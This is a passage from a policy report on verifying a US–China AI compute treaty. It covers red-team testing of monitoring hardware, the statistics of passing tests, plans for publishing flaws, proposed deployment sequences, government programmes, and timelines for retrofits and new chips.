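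### What the testbed cannot show

Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take almost 20 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so the red team can only attempt a small imitation of the violation that the reference agreement is meant to catch, such as running undeclared work on a few of the chips.

The 10% target looks reasonable at this size, where it equals the output of about one and a half chips. But in a hall of 10,000 H100s at half speed, 10% of a year's computing is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for three undeclared runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. Random errors would largely cancel out over a year, but a consistent underestimate would add up, and a cheat would look for work that the estimator undercounts. The results would be more useful if they included the largest underestimate the red team could produce as well as the average error on benchmarks.

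Lucid says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators is an unsolved problem, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices in the data path and confirming that each is installed properly. At eight accelerators per server, a site of that size would have 12,500 servers to equip and check. The testbed also cannot verify anything about undeclared chips that lack the equipment. Lucid expects to measure and limit side channels, not eliminate them, and says that "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack".

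The results will also apply mainly to one type of design. Lucid's system relies on keys and protected areas inside the servers. Cankaya's design for MIRI relies on recomputation and guards, so a red team would have to attack the guards, the cables and the comparison between clusters. A trial of Lucid's attestations would therefore provide little evidence about Cankaya's design, whether or not the red team broke them.

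A successful trial could still put Lucid's design at about level 7 on the European readiness scale for a small research cluster, since the equipment would be working in a cluster that people use. Any report of the rating would have to state what access and resources the red team had, and the rating would not apply to a frontier data centre.

### What a clean result shows

Suppose a red team makes 30 attempts to run undeclared work, and the system catches all of them. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 30 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is about 9.5%. A perfect score therefore doesn't rule out, at 95% confidence, an attack that works almost one time in ten.

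The table shows how slowly this limit falls. The last column uses a success rate from a real contest held in March and April 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025), a company that organises public red-teaming contests.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if the true rate is 3.4% |
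|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | Under 0.01% |

Tricking a language model takes a few typed sentences, but an attack on a server may take weeks, so a red team testing hardware is unlikely to manage hundreds of attempts. If its attacks had the same 3.4% success rate, 30 attempts would all fail about a third of the time.

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is rarely true of a single team's attempts. If its 30 attempts were variations on five ideas, the evidence would be closer to that of five attempts, and a success rate of up to 45% would remain plausible. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was weak against only five of their 20 families of disguise, so a red team that picked five families at random would have had a 19% chance of missing all five of those.

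A state could buy the same servers, rebuild the system from its published design and practise in secret, where failure has no consequences. By the time it cheated for real, it would be using its best method rather than one picked at random, and that method might work nearly every time. A red team's average success rate across its attempts is a poor guide to how often that method would work.

The effort an attack takes is more informative. Suppose six people work for six months (36 person-months) without finding a break. If breaks turn up at a steady average rate, this result gives 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 12 person-months on average. A hundred equally skilled people could do 12 person-months of work in less than four days. In practice, the work would not divide so neatly, but no affordable trial can match the effort available to a major power.

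A trial gives stronger evidence when the system fails than when it passes. One working attack proves a flaw, while a pass shows only that a team with particular skills, access and time did not find one. A pass should still rule out attacks that take few resources, which makes companies and small groups less worrying as potential attackers.

Engineers can sometimes supplement trials of small components with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Baker and colleagues suggest it for narrow parts of a system. It is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, and a proof about a design cannot show that the factory built the component correctly.

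### Designing the gate

A treaty could require equipment to pass a red-team trial before governments order it in quantity. The trial's value would depend on how closely the red team's conditions resemble those of a cheating state.

Petrie and colleagues want enclosures for AI chips to resist "even highly-motivated nation states". No test can reproduce a state's budget, but the parties could set the attackers' budget in proportion to the value of what the equipment protects. At about $47,000 per accelerator, the figure implied by the network-tap estimates, a hall of 10,000 is worth around $470 million, and one per cent of that would be $4.7 million. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in its 2025 contest, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for the new version. Prizes of that size can attract people who need only a computer.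 Attacks on hardware also require a laboratory and spare devices to destroy, so most of the money should probably go to funded teams, with open prizes for attacks on the software.

The cheapest way to make the test harder is to give the red team more time. Lucid allots 18 months for building, attacking and repairing the system, and does not specify how much of that time the red team gets. A state could start looking for weaknesses when the design became public and continue for the life of the treaty. A gate should give the red team at least several uninterrupted months to attack the finished system, followed by another round against the repaired one.

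The red team should start with the access the prover would have. Lucid's arrangement does this well, because the institute that hosts the machines also directs the attacks. But an institute may be reluctant to damage servers that its own users need, so the team should also receive spare copies it can cut open. The team should also be allowed to alter a few devices before installation, as a corrupt factory might.

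The attackers should have the full design, the source code and the alarm thresholds. Some teams could work without them to show how much protection secrecy adds. If a system survives only when its thresholds stay secret, a single spy or disloyal employee could defeat it, and its rating should reflect that.

The parties need to define what counts as a successful attack before testing begins. For a meter, it might be running undeclared work equal to 5% of the cluster's capacity for a month without triggering an alarm. For a tap, it could be extracting more information than the agreed report contains. The results should include the extra resources the attack required, such as the doubled chip-hours in Scher and Thiergart's example.

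Finally, attacks should come at times that the people running the monitor do not know, with long honest periods in between. The honest periods are needed to measure false alarms, since a device that raised an alarm every day would catch every attack but be useless.

### Who pays and who attacks

If the builder paid the red team, the team would have a reason to go easy on the builder's system. Governments may also favor a result, hoping for a pass if they want a treaty and a failure if they oppose one. For the reference agreement, it would be fairest for both governments to fund the trials equally and to pay the red team for its time whatever it finds, plus a bonus for each new flaw.

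Each government will trust its own experts most, so experts from both countries should take part. Amodo names as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Those scientists were all trying to measure the same thing accurately, whereas in a red-team trial either government might find a flaw and keep it secret.

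The parties can reduce a team's temptation to hide flaws by giving each team a task that suits its interests. The verifier's experts would play the cheating operator, since they want to know how the other side could deceive them. The prover's experts would look for leaks, since they want to protect their own secrets. Some temptation would remain because both countries would install the same equipment. An American team that found a way to fool a meter could report it to stop China from using it, or keep it secret so that the United States could use it in its own data centres.

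A third team from a country outside the pact would help, because it would have less reason to hide a flaw. The European institute in Lucid's project is a rough example, although governments would want to know about its ties to either side. Intelligence agencies may be the most capable attackers that Baker and colleagues suggest, but they rarely publish their methods. The other parties can confirm a failure if an agency demonstrates it, but they would have to trust its report of a pass.

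### Publishing flaws without helping cheats

Publishing red-team results could help states cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification "could serve as a guide for evaders", but argues that it adds little to what evaders could work out anyway, while more detailed proposals benefit governance. That argument is plausible for a paper about methods but less convincing for a report on a tested attack, which would save evaders much more work.

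There are good reasons to publish red-team reports. A state that can obtain the equipment may well find a flaw itself, and if nobody publishes it, the verifier may go on trusting a broken monitor. Publication also lets other engineers check whether a repair works. If only the builder's government knows a system's weaknesses, the other government has no good reason to accept the system.

This reply is strong for software, which engineers can patch, and weaker for a flaw in thousands of chips or enclosures that nobody can repair. Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise in which experts publicly vet some details while others stay confidential, so that both known and unknown mechanisms deter cheating. The verifier's random selections are the easiest thing to keep secret, because a prover can know exactly how a check works without knowing which records or chips the verifier will pick next.

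Under a workable rule, the parties would publish after each round which claims held and which failed, the attackers' access, time and budget, and the general type of attack. They would publish the technical details once the builder had repaired the flaw, or after a fixed period if the flaw remained. Software researchers commonly allow about 90 days, but hardware would need longer.

If nobody can repair a flaw, both governments would receive the details at the same time, while the public would learn only that the monitoring equipment's rating had dropped. Each government would then know how to cheat, but also what to look for in the other's data centres. Informing only one government would be worse, because it could cheat while the other relied on the equipment.

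Lucid's commitment to publish negative findings is compatible with such a rule. Most importantly, it required agreement on publication before testing. Once a flaw is known, every party has an interest in how it is described, and agreement would be much harder to reach.

### When to test again

A pass in a red-team trial should expire. NIST argues that security evaluations of AI models must keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to particular defences. Attackers would do the same to treaty verification equipment, and they would have more money.

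Each new generation of accelerators would also need its own trial, and firmware changes far more often than chips do. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests routine audits against a security standard written for AI hardware. These audits could cover the smaller firmware changes.

World-class attackers are too scarce to test every update, so the treaty's secretariat could keep a library of every attack that has worked and run them all automatically against each new version. It would bring in a full red team for a new generation of chips, a major redesign or a newly published type of attack. Even without any of these, a pass could lapse after a year, and a smaller team would then spend a few weeks trying ideas that have emerged since the last trial.

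## Which steps come first: proposed sequences and government programmes

The verification equipment for a treaty will be ready at different times, and some of it will need another red-team trial with each new generation of chips. Someone therefore has to decide what to build first and what the two governments can safely agree to before the rest is finished. Researchers have proposed several sequences, which differ on whether to start with devices attached to existing chips or with new chips, and on how strict the rules should be while verification is weak.

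### Five proposed sequences

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose starting with devices outside the AI chip that each do one narrow job, such as recording hashes of network traffic. The two governments would also build and guard a neutral data centre together, where software would check the data behind the hashes without showing it to either side. They estimate that states cannot yet verify rules about computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort.

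This view rests on four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work too.

They also suggest that a verifier could examine records only after an agreed delay, which the parties could change over the life of the agreement. A delay would protect recent secrets, but it is a poor fit for the reference agreement. A large cluster can pass 10²⁵ FLOP within weeks, so with a six-month delay the other government would learn of such a run long after it had ended.

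Cankaya's system overview for MIRI also begins with retrofits, because new AI hardware takes years to arrive. The design includes no jointly trusted data centre, so no step has to wait for a chip that both governments trust. Cankaya does not explicitly put inference before training, but the design leads to that order, because taps are easier to fit around a small group of chips serving customers than around a training cluster. Engineers still have to find out whether glass splitters work on a cluster's fastest internal links under realistic conditions. Cankaya says the answer will determine whether taps inside the cluster can be installed quickly and at a realistic cost.

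Scher and Thiergart recommend starting early on research that needs serial time, which extra people and money cannot shorten. A new chip is the clearest example, because the factory has to wait for the designers to finish and the testers have to wait for the factory.

The FlexHEG researchers, including Ammann and Dalrymple, would build the checks into or around new accelerators, with seals and cameras as a stopgap.

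*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequence for the rules as well as the equipment. Its draft treaty would first halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available, then relax the limits as verification matured.

Pairing the strictest rules with the weakest verification can make sense, because a strict rule can be easier to check than a lenient one. If inspectors find a hall's chips switched off and sealed, they do not need to know what the chips compute. If the hall may run chatbots but not train models, inspectors need taps and recomputation to check what its chips are doing.

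In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) see this as a reason to worry. They expect that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would have to depend on intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" AI development could become a euphemism for pausing it.

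A strict limit also makes small hidden sites matter more. At half speed, 100 H100s would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the strictest threshold in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, in about four months. A halt therefore needs less equipment at declared sites but much better intelligence about undeclared ones.

### What needs no new technology

Under any of these sequences, governments could start with chip counts, inspections, cameras and shipment records. Harack and colleagues recommend that states track both AI chips and the equipment that makes them, and that they avoid putting AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, so that future inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. Following the siting advice is far cheaper before a data centre is built than afterwards.

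Interviews and other checks that rely on staff are also relatively quick to set up, but Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

A chip count alone can settle some questions. At the peak speed that Baker and colleagues use, a hall of 10,000 H100s can do at most about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, so by itself it cannot finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. But if developers can spread one run over many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume, a country with a million such chips could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in under two weeks at half speed. For a major AI power, a count shows how much computing is possible, and inspectors need other evidence to find out what operators did with the chips.

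Fist and colleagues want US intelligence agencies to look for large foreign clusters with satellite images, infrared sensors, informants, intercepted communications and chip supply-chain records. If governments reached a deal before taps and meters were ready, the agencies would probably have to do much of the checking.

### A possible order for the reference agreement

The table combines the published proposals with the tests described in earlier sections and applies them to the reference agreement. No government or research group has proposed the stages in this form.

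| Stage | What somebody must show first | What the parties could then agree | What the stage depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declare and count | Inspectors' chip counts in several halls match shipment records | Advance notice of training runs above a high threshold, such as 10²⁷ FLOP | Access to buildings, and intelligence about undeclared sites |
| 2. Record outside traffic | Taps keep up with the worst traffic an operator can create, the prover's engineers find no leak, and inspectors find the cables a red team hides | Hashes of everything that enters or leaves declared halls, for later checks | The list of halls from stage 1, plus guards and cameras |
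| 3. Check inference | Three separately trusted clusters reach the same verdicts while a red team controls one of them | Random checks that most halls do only the customer work they declare | Working taps, and agreed rules for handling mismatches |
| 4. Check training | Reruns of random steps expose extra work that a red team added to a run on several hundred accelerators | A lower threshold, with checks on the size of each declared run | Taps inside the hall or a boundary around the whole cluster, and fast memory wipes |
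| 5. Build checks into hardware | Guarantee processors and enclosures withstand laboratories that have the full design | Fewer visits by inspectors, and coverage of smaller sites | Chipmakers' cooperation, and a way for both governments to check the factories |

The reference agreement's threshold falls as verification improves, whereas the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues starts strict and loosens. They differ because the reference agreement is meant to give warning, which is useful even if it covers only the largest runs. The draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, so it cannot allow large runs while engineers finish the taps.

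Stage 1 is weaker than it looks, because the largest hidden cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten consider possible could pass even 10²⁷ FLOP within months. Under stage 3, a laboratory could still declare a training run and secretly do twice the computing it declared. Until stage 4 works, inspectors would have only rough evidence of the true amount, such as power readings.

Checking training before inference would close that gap sooner, and one could argue for this order because the reference agreement is about training. The argument for checking inference first is that it is easier and leaves fewer halls to watch.

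The stages follow the order in which governments would come to rely on the equipment, but engineers should start building it in a different order. Under Scher and Thiergart's rule, research for stage 5 should begin at the same time as stage 1, because new chips take the longest to develop.

### Retrofit first or new chips first

The usual argument for retrofits is speed, but Harack and colleagues also raise the problem of trust. Adding a function inside an accelerator might require the active participation of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither government could be sure the new function had no hidden purpose. A device that only hashes traffic can be made with older, simpler manufacturing, perhaps in a factory that both governments supervise.

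One of their two designs still relies on features inside the chip, namely the confidential computing that leading accelerators already support. The other uses new networking devices. They suggest running both so that a flaw in one does not defeat the whole system. Cankaya would not depend on the chip features, because he doubts that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist the vendors' own governments.

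Supporters of new chips can point out that a retrofitted tap needs guards for as long as it is in use and cannot cover an undeclared hall, where a chip that needs periodic authorisation would not run. They can also cite Ansari's warning that the opportunity to build verification into accelerators is closing.

The two camps overlap. Onni Aarne, who wrote the technical report on FlexHEG with James Petrie, is also one of the many co-authors of Harack's report, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Fist and colleagues list attached meters alongside functions inside chips and favour pursuing several approaches in parallel. If both programmes started today, the retrofits would probably be ready first.

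The choice matters because so few people can do the work. Fist and colleagues write that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and they call that count optimistic. If these specialists have to choose, the case for retrofits is stronger, because engineers can test them on existing machines without a chipmaker's help. A few specialists could still start on the slowest parts of the chip work, such as agreeing on a published design.

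China's chip purchases are another reason to favour retrofits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that continues, functions built into Nvidia's next chips will cover a shrinking share of Chinese data centres. A network tap can record traffic from either country's accelerators, although rerunning work done on Chinese chips would still require software that reproduces how those chips round their results.

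### Which claims governments want checked

Builders also lack a customer who will say what the equipment is for. Amodo says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, because some tools can check several rules and others only one. It gives three examples:

- A group of chips is doing only inference.
- The chips are running a particular model that has passed certain tests.
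- Training is following agreed code and data.

A power meter might be enough to verify the first claim, if the operator does not disguise the work well. The second needs recomputation or attestation, and the third needs detailed training records. The reference agreement depends on another claim, that no undeclared run has passed the threshold. For that claim, the amount of computing matters more than the model or the data.

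The detailed records Cankaya proposes would let governments choose the rules later. One possible rule in the overview is that a model's written reasoning must stay readable by people. A FLOP total could not show whether a model met that rule. Cankaya asks whether the proposal tries to do too much. For the reference agreement it probably does, and Daley's argument suggests that states would resist the extra exposure.

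Amodo wants many more teams to design systems for specific claims, an approach it calls "radical optionality". Cankaya thinks that tight timelines call for strategic bets and that the lack of a shared vision is holding the field back. Because the field has around 50 specialists, concentrating on one design makes sense, but only if that design can check the claims governments eventually want verified. Even a provisional list of those claims from the US or Chinese government would help, at almost no cost.

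### The open letter and the Institute for Progress's proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 people signed at first, including chief executives and chief scientists. Fist and colleagues counted more than 1,300 by early August.

According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to do so. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare these tools, not to slow development now. Fist and colleagues observe that the request is general enough to cover many policies.

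Their own report is more specific. Six of its 23 recommendations concern verification:

- **A consortium.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would decide what to verify and by when, then fund teams to build it.
- **Shared test hardware.** AI companies and cloud providers would supply machines on which researchers could build and break prototypes. A single rack can cost over $3 million, and an ideal cluster might cost tens of millions.
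- **Prizes.** Small prizes would reward answers to well-defined problems, such as recognising disguised training from power readings or making zero-knowledge proofs cheaper. A larger contest would give teams their own clusters.
- **A pilot data centre.** Engineers would put the parts together and show that they work on frontier workloads at a reasonable cost, while intelligence agencies and other expert attackers looked for ways round them.
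- **Research programmes.** DARPA, the US military's research agency, would pay for complete prototypes, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science.
- **Intelligence.** US agencies would learn to monitor foreign computing without the other state's help.

In the larger contest, teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, for example to run models but not train them. They would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. Each cluster would draw less than a megawatt, enough for nearly 1,000 H100s on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. At half speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months, so a team could attempt a full-sized violation of a treaty with that threshold, which is not possible on Lucid's smaller testbed.

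Fist and colleagues acknowledge that no contest can match the attacks a major power would mount, and that US government involvement might make other governments trust the technology less. They would prefer those governments to take part, or at least be able to see the work, but think speed probably matters more.

That choice could cause delay later. Under the reference agreement, China would have to install equipment that American agencies had designed and tested by attacking it, partly in secret. Chinese engineers would have good reason to repeat the tests before accepting the equipment, or to insist on their own. Publishing the designs from the start would reduce the delay without slowing the American programme much.

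Fist and colleagues cite Project Vela, which the US military ran to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban, as a precedent for the DARPA programme. Vela included satellites that could watch for nuclear explosions without Soviet permission. A network tap in a Chinese data centre would need China's consent, so an American programme can prepare the equipment but cannot install it there on its own.

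### What governments have done

Governments have so far funded parts of this work. A government-funded research institute in Europe is hosting Lucid's testbed, and the British agency ARIA published the technical report on FlexHEG. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation in which an outside institute tested a Google model inside a secure enclave, without Google seeing the test questions or the institute seeing the model's weights. The enclave belonged to Google, which is acceptable for a company and its evaluator but would not satisfy a rival government. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate evaluation with its own private questions.

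Talks between the United States and China have moved more slowly. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Officials also discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. It was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. A working channel could also carry advance declarations of training runs, which are the core of the reference agreement.

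Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports Trump saying that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards on AI. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

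None of these reported outcomes involves checking a data centre or running a joint pilot. The military commitment is also in the area that is hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of work, because inspecting a weapon reveals too much about it.

Other American statements and policies that week pointed away from a treaty. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). On 15 November, the State Department had announced a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting AI supply chains, partly against theft and smuggling. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive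 groupings. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent.

The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue. A modest agreement on verification is still possible through lower-level talks. Fist and colleagues suggest that the two governments use their AI dialogue to discuss which verification technologies they would accept, and whether they would inspect each other or use a third party. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would also look for ways to share methods of testing advanced AI systems. Having both governments examine the same open-source network tap would be a small addition to that agenda and would not require either to reveal anything about its own data centres.

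Other countries could run a pilot without waiting for the United States and China. Fist and colleagues recommend that the ten members of an international network of AI institutes, which include the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, work together on verification and cooperate with their Chinese equivalents. American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in third countries, so a treaty would need inspectors there in any case. Two of these governments could install taps in each other's public research clusters and let each other's engineers attack them.

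## How many years the path would take

A joint pilot in two public research clusters could start within months. Equipment that lets the United States and China check most of each other's AI chips is much further away, and published estimates range from "almost immediately" to more than eight years. The estimates differ mostly because they use different definitions of "finished". A device that works in a lab may arrive years before a function built into most of the world's chips.

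### What each estimate counts as finished

For new chips, other researchers rely on a 2024 estimate that Aarne, Fist and Withers made for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports their estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance functions inside a chip. The new chips would then need another four years to become widespread enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Ansari gives "6 to 8+ years" for the mechanisms a treaty most needs, but bases that figure on the same estimate.

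| What counts as finished | Estimate | Source | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Almost immediately | Scher and Thiergart, 2024; MIRI, 2026 | States let them in |
| The US government requires a security mechanism for exported chips | One year after the law takes effect | Chip Security Act, committee version of March 2026 | On-site audits would be enough |
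| An independent red team attacks a system on 16 accelerators | 18 months | Lucid Computing | The system does not have to pass |
| Engineers design and test one version of FlexHEG for existing chips | Under two years | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Strong political commitment |
| The complete FlexHEG design reaches readiness level 5 or 6 | Three years | Ammann and Dalrymple | About $30 million |
| States can verify rules about computing in data centres | Five years | Harack and colleagues, 2025 | Serious effort |
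| Enclosures combine very high physical security with sophisticated checks on workloads | "Several years" | Petrie and colleagues, 2025 | Early versions may be less secure |
| Enough chips in service contain the new functions | 5.5 to 8 years | Aarne and colleagues, 2024 | Leading chip firms do the development |

Lucid's 18 months and Aarne's eight years are compatible because Lucid's estimate covers two servers and Aarne's covers most chips in service. Neither timeline includes a stage for negotiation. The table also has no firm date for equipment that has withstood attack by a state's laboratory. The closest estimate is "several years," which has no upper limit.

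Some of these figures estimate how long the work would take, not when anyone will do it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years. Seventeen months later, Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the design or tested it against physical attacks. The estimate may still be right about the engineering, since the work had little funding. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and they expected another $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms of all kinds after an announcement in 2025. Even with the full $10 million, the total is less than half of what Ammann and Dalrymple would spend.

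Staff are scarce too. A mechanism that Scher and Thiergart grade Medium could need nearly 200 experts for a year, and they give that grade to recomputation, the trusted data centre and tamper-proof chips, among others. Fist and colleagues' optimistic count puts the whole field at barely 50 people, so a mechanism that needed 150 expert-years would occupy all of them for three years. Governments could recruit security engineers from other fields, but they have not yet done so on that scale.

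The field's history is a rough check on the shorter estimates. Amodo traces the field's beginning to a paper published in 2020, a month before the release of GPT-3. Pilots on racks of working accelerators came about six years later, though few people were working on the problem for most of that time.

### New chips: mid-2032 to the end of 2034

If leading chip firms start development at the end of 2026, then by Aarne and colleagues' figures they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the new chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Each year of delay in starting would make both dates a year later.

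The chips could plausibly spread in four years. If chipmakers doubled their output every year, all switched to the new design at once and no chip wore out, the new design would make up half of all chips after one year, three quarters after two and 94% after four. Output has sometimes grown faster. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 0.5 million H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5–2 million in 2024.

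The other 6% matters because in this example the number of older chips has not fallen. Epoch AI counts some 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If a state kept 200,000 older chips, about 1% of that total, and each ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, together they could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. The schedule therefore depends on retiring older chips as well as on adding new ones. If accelerators last about three years, most of the older chips would wear out or become uneconomic within the four years, but inspectors would have to confirm that owners had scrapped them.

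The schedule also leaves no time for a failed red-team trial. If attackers found a flaw in the finished silicon that firmware updates couldn't fix, the chipmakers would have to correct the design and start the four years again. Even a one-year correction would move the earliest date from mid-2032 to mid-2033.

### Retrofits: what must follow an attacked pilot

Lucid's announcement gives no start date for its 18-month trial, but in a post written after 28 July 2026, Amodo described the testbed as operating. If the 18 months began around then, the trial will end in early 2028.

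Lucid calls a pilot that has been attacked "only one rung on the ladder". If the system withstands the attacks, Lucid considers it ready to be developed into a reference design and scaled up, but sets no dates for that work. The durations below are illustrative guesses based on the evidence in the middle column.

| Step after the trial | What sets the pace | Illustrative duration |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaws and attack the system again | A red team needs several uninterrupted months with the finished system | 6–12 months |
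| Attack a pilot on thousands of accelerators | Lucid allows 18 months for two servers and calls scaling unsolved | 12–18 months |
| Both governments inspect the design and order devices | Tapping copper links would need altered chips, at least a year from production | 6–18 months |
| Install the devices in declared halls and check each installation | A site with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 eight-chip servers | 3–12 months |

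Together the steps take between 27 months and five years, so retrofits could be working in declared halls between mid-2030 and early 2033. Both dates are about two years earlier than those for the new chips. Retrofits would achieve less, though, because they still need guards and do not cover undeclared halls.

Governments could save time by ordering devices while the large pilot was still running. They would risk having to scrap the devices, although the risk is smaller for those built on FPGAs, which can be reconfigured.

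A recomputation system might follow a different timetable. Amodo has given no completion date for its pilot, and the separately trusted clusters do not exist yet. But Lucid's planned recomputation prototypes could put both approaches on a similar schedule.

States that wanted an agreement sooner could accept more intrusive verification. Scher and Thiergart think that access, such as inspectors inside data centres, can often replace technology that does not exist yet. In their view, with substantial political will, many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon. The timeline therefore depends partly on how many foreign inspectors each government will tolerate.

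### What money can shorten

More money shortens work that engineers can do in parallel. For example, they could collect the 3,000 board-years needed to measure false triggers in enclosures by running 36,000 boards for a month. Chip inspection for hidden changes can also be sped up this way. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, and removing and scanning them one after another is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest stripping many copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them all at once. A hundred H100s at about $30,000 each would cost about $3 million, and inspectors would need more copies to remove noise from the images.

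Other steps take calendar time whatever the budget. A month of testing on 36,000 boards cannot show whether a sensor's battery fails in its third year. A new chip has to be designed, then made, then attacked. Attackers also need time to come up with ideas, though hiring more of them helps somewhat.

Scher and Thiergart list the work that has to start early, including FlexHEG, data centres that both sides trust, protection of model weights against theft, chips that can run models but not train them, and tracking of chips and their supply chain. Tracking is technically simple but gets harder with delay, because somebody has to trace every chip sold before a registry opens. Starting this work early would cost little compared with a data centre, and a government could stop it if no agreement followed.

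### What could speed up or slow down the work

AI could shorten the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that better models could reduce the labour of formal verification and help find vulnerabilities in designs. AI agents might eventually act as auditors too, examining a laboratory's records and then having their memories wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. But the same tools would help a state look for ways round the equipment, so designing it faster would not necessarily make it trustworthy sooner.

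A crisis could bring in money and people. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 2001 attacks as evidence that a severe threat can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. But factories would still need time to produce finished chips. Governments that had already paid for pilots would have tested equipment to order, while the others would have to rely on inspectors.

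Negotiation could lengthen the path. The nuclear non-proliferation regime took decades to build and still has gaps, as Ansari notes. Haydn Belfield, who has proposed similar institutions for AI, accepts that they might also take years or decades. Diplomats can negotiate while engineers build, so negotiation adds to the schedule only if it takes longer than the engineering. But governments have to agree on a threshold and on what the equipment may record before anyone can settle the final design.

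Installation could take longer than the table above allows. Baker and colleagues think precise checks might need a sensor or tap for every accelerator in a data centre, which would mean making and fitting millions of devices. One device per server rack would be enough if the parties accepted larger errors. If all 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count sat in racks of 72, one per rack would come to about 280,000 devices.

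New attacks could also undo finished work. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Firmware updates can fix some such flaws. Baker and colleagues calculate that if 4 million H100s had a hardware flaw, replacing them would cost $120 billion. A treaty that relied on one mechanism would have little protection while the chips were being replaced.

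### Whether the manufacturing window closes first

Ansari worries that the equipment will arrive after governments have lost the power to require it. A few companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a few governments could require a new function in almost every accelerator. Ansari expects this concentration to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in an optimistic one. New chips that become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 would at best just meet the pessimistic date, but would beat the optimistic one by one to three and a half years.

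These dates are one researcher's scenarios, and the studies Ansari cites disagree about how fast China is catching up. One describes its chipmaking as generations behind in key segments, while another reports that domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Belfield estimates that China is years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency. Export controls may also affect the date, since a game-theoretic study found that very strict controls can push a rival to innovate faster.

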